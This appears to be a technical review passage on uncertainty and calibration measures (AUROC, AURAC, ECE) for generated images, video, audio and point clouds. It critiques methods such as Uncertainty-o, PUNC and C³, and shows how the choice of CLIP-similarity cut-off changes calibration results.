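Zhang and colleagues report AUROC and ECE for generated images, video, audio and point clouds (sets of points in space that outline an object). Calculating either measure requires marking each output right or wrong. According to the supplement, each model's initial output "is compared with the ground truth" to decide whether it contains hallucinations. The supplement doesn't specify a judge, quality measure or cut-off for outputs other than text.

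The program computes the score as it does for text answers, except that the model OneLLM-7B first captions each output and the program clusters the captions. Zhang and colleagues chose captions because the multimodal models they tried were poor at judging directly whether two outputs, such as two point clouds, meant the same thing.

| Output | Model | AUROC | AURAC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Stable Diffusion | 0.595 | 0.745 | 0.083 |
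| Video | VideoFusion | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.155 |
| Audio | AnyGPT | 0.535 | 0.814 | 0.113 |
| Point clouds | RGB2Point | 0.511 | 0.442 | 0.320 |

On audio, Uncertainty-o had a fairly low calibration error (an ECE of 0.113) but almost no discrimination. A constant score would probably have had a lower ECE. When a score orders outputs almost at random, its AURAC is close to the model's accuracy. The two comparison methods had AUROCs of 0.460 and 0.481 and AURACs of 0.746 and 0.728, so the model was probably right about 75% of the time. If so, giving every clip an uncertainty score of 0.25 would produce an ECE close to zero.

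The audio benchmark, VCTK, consists of people reading sentences aloud, which may explain the poor discrimination. A captioner might describe both a correct reading and a garbled one as "a woman speaking", and the program would then put them in the same group.

On point clouds, Uncertainty-o had neither good calibration nor good discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.511. GAVIE, a comparison method that uses an external model to score outputs, had an AUROC of 0.279, much worse than guessing. Reversing the order of its scores would give 0.721, well above Uncertainty-o's result. An operator without labels would not know to reverse them, but an AUROC this low suggests that the labels or the direction of the scores should be checked.

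Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler approach on images, cycle consistency, which captions the output and compares the caption with the prompt, much as PUNC does. Uncertainty-o, which generates several extra images, discriminated only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.595 against 0.577 for cycle consistency.

### PUNC and labels for prompts

Franchi and colleagues label the prompts so that they don't have to judge the pictures. They mix detailed prompts for ordinary photographs with prompts that are unfamiliar, vague or misspelled, and use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score separates the two kinds.

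PUNC compares texts because differences between pixels can be misleading. For example, swapping the black and white stripes of a zebra changes most of its pixels, but the image still shows a zebra. PUNC measures the overlap between prompt and caption using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the prompt's content that appears in the caption, and low recall suggests that the model lacked the knowledge to draw what the user asked for. Precision is the share of the caption's content that appears in the prompt, and low precision suggests that the prompt left many details unspecified.

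The table gives AUROCs averaged over up to four image models. The first three rows use recall and the others use precision. BERTScore, unlike ROUGE-L, compares the meanings of words through their embeddings. The last column gives the best method that compares pictures directly.

| Prompts to detect | PUNC, ROUGE-L | PUNC, BERTScore | Best image comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
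| Remote sensing images | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Vague prompts | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The perfect result for vague prompts probably reflects the length of the prompts more than the pictures. These prompts consist of "An image of" and a class name, while the ordinary ones are long and detailed. If a caption has 30 words and the prompt has four, at most four of the caption's words can match, so precision is at most 13% however good the picture is. Counting the words in the prompt would probably work just as well. With BERTScore, which depends less on exact wording, the AUROC falls to 0.59.

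The captioning model could also explain the results for unfamiliar prompts. If it is poor at interpreting microscope images, it may describe a good one badly, and PUNC will wrongly count the mismatch as the image model's uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that the captioning model can introduce biases and inaccuracies.

A model can draw an unfamiliar subject well or an ordinary one badly, so even a perfect AUROC in this test would not show that a score can be used to find bad pictures. The test doesn't measure the error rate of pictures at any given score, so it can't be used to check calibration or risk-linearity.

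### A cut-off for robot video

A cut-off is easier to justify when there is one true outcome to compare with. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict what a camera will see when a robot arm makes a given sequence of movements. The researchers can measure the error by comparing the prediction with a recording of what happened.

Their method, C³, works on a compressed version of the video, in which each small region is described by several numbers. A predicted number x̂ counts as accurate if it lies within a tolerance ε of the true number x*:

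|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε

A small network attached to the video model estimates the probability that each number is accurate. It is trained with the Brier score or cross-entropy, both proper scoring rules, and tested with expected calibration error (ECE). Because it estimates confidence while the video is being generated, it needs no repeated sampling, and the program can colour the doubtful parts of each frame.

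One version fixes ε before training. Another sorts the errors into ranges and estimates a probability for each range. The most flexible version takes ε as an input, so a user can ask for the chance of an error below 0.1 and then below 0.2. The second probability should never be lower than the first, but the formula for this version does not enforce that.

Mei and colleagues report that C³ is well calibrated on recordings of robot arms, but much of a robot video is often a still background that is easy to predict. If the ECE averages mostly over that background, it can be low even when the confidence is wrong around the gripper, where mistakes matter most. Reporting ECE separately for the moving parts would show whether this happens.

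The same approach works less well for open-ended prompts. Many different videos would be good outputs for "a cat doing something", but scoring them by their distance from one reference video would count most of them as wrong.

### From similarity to human judgement

A straight line against CLIP similarity is a straight line against human-judged error only under certain conditions. Suppose that average similarity c falls in a straight line with the uncertainty score s:

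c = a − bs

If the share of pictures that people reject also falls in a straight line with similarity, as d − ec, and the uncertainty score adds no further information about rejection once the similarity is known, the error rate is:

r(s) = d − e(a − bs) = (d − ea) + ebs

This is a rising line if b and e are positive. If people instead reject nearly everything below some level of similarity and accept nearly everything above it, the line bends.

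For example, let average similarity be 0.35 − 0.10s, with normally distributed variation around it and a standard deviation of 0.02. Equal numbers of pictures have each of five uncertainty scores, and every picture below the cut-off counts as wrong:

| Uncertainty score | Average similarity | Wrong, cut-off 0.28 | Wrong, cut-off 0.30 | Wrong, cut-off 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.350 | 0% | 1% | 7% |
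| 0.25 | 0.325 | 1% | 11% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 0.275 | 60% | 89% | 99% |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 93% | 99% | 100% |

Similarity falls at a steady rate, but the error rate rises unevenly. With a cut-off of 0.30, the error rate rises by about 10 percentage points over the first step and 39 over the next. The correlation between score and error rate is still 0.98.

ECE also depends on the cut-off. In the table, it is 0.06 with a cut-off of 0.30 and 0.16 with either of the others, although the pictures and their uncertainty scores are the same. The AUROC is about 0.94 with all three. A researcher could make a score look well calibrated by trying several cut-offs and reporting only the lowest ECE, so researchers should fix the cut-off before computing the scores. Zhang and colleagues state no cut-off, so their ECEs for generated media are hard to compare with anyone else's.

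There is little evidence on how closely CLIP follows human judgement in these tests. In the S-QUBED study, Mei and colleagues compared several automatic quality measures and chose CLIP similarity to the real video because it had the most significant rank correlation with uncertainty. They found that as human-annotated uncertainty rose, the generated videos varied more and became less similar to the real one. This supports a downward trend, but not a linear one. The annotations also measured how uncertain the task seemed to people, not whether viewers would reject a particular video. A vague prompt allows many good videos that look unlike the real one, so similarity may fall even if viewers are satisfied with every video.

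CLIP similarity can also be misleading for single pictures. A picture with the right objects in the wrong arrangement may still get a high similarity to its caption. Some captions may get low similarity with any picture, so an uncertainty score could correlate with CLIP similarity by detecting unusual captions instead of bad pictures. MS-COCO allows a partial check because each caption comes with a real photograph. Researchers could subtract the generated picture's similarity from the photograph's and test whether the difference still correlates with the uncertainty score.

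In a more direct test, several people would accept or reject each of a few hundred outputs. The researchers could then plot the share of rejections against the uncertainty score, without CLIP or a similarity cut-off. This would also give calibration a clear meaning when there is no single right answer, since a score of 0.3 would be calibrated if people rejected outputs with that score 30% of the time.
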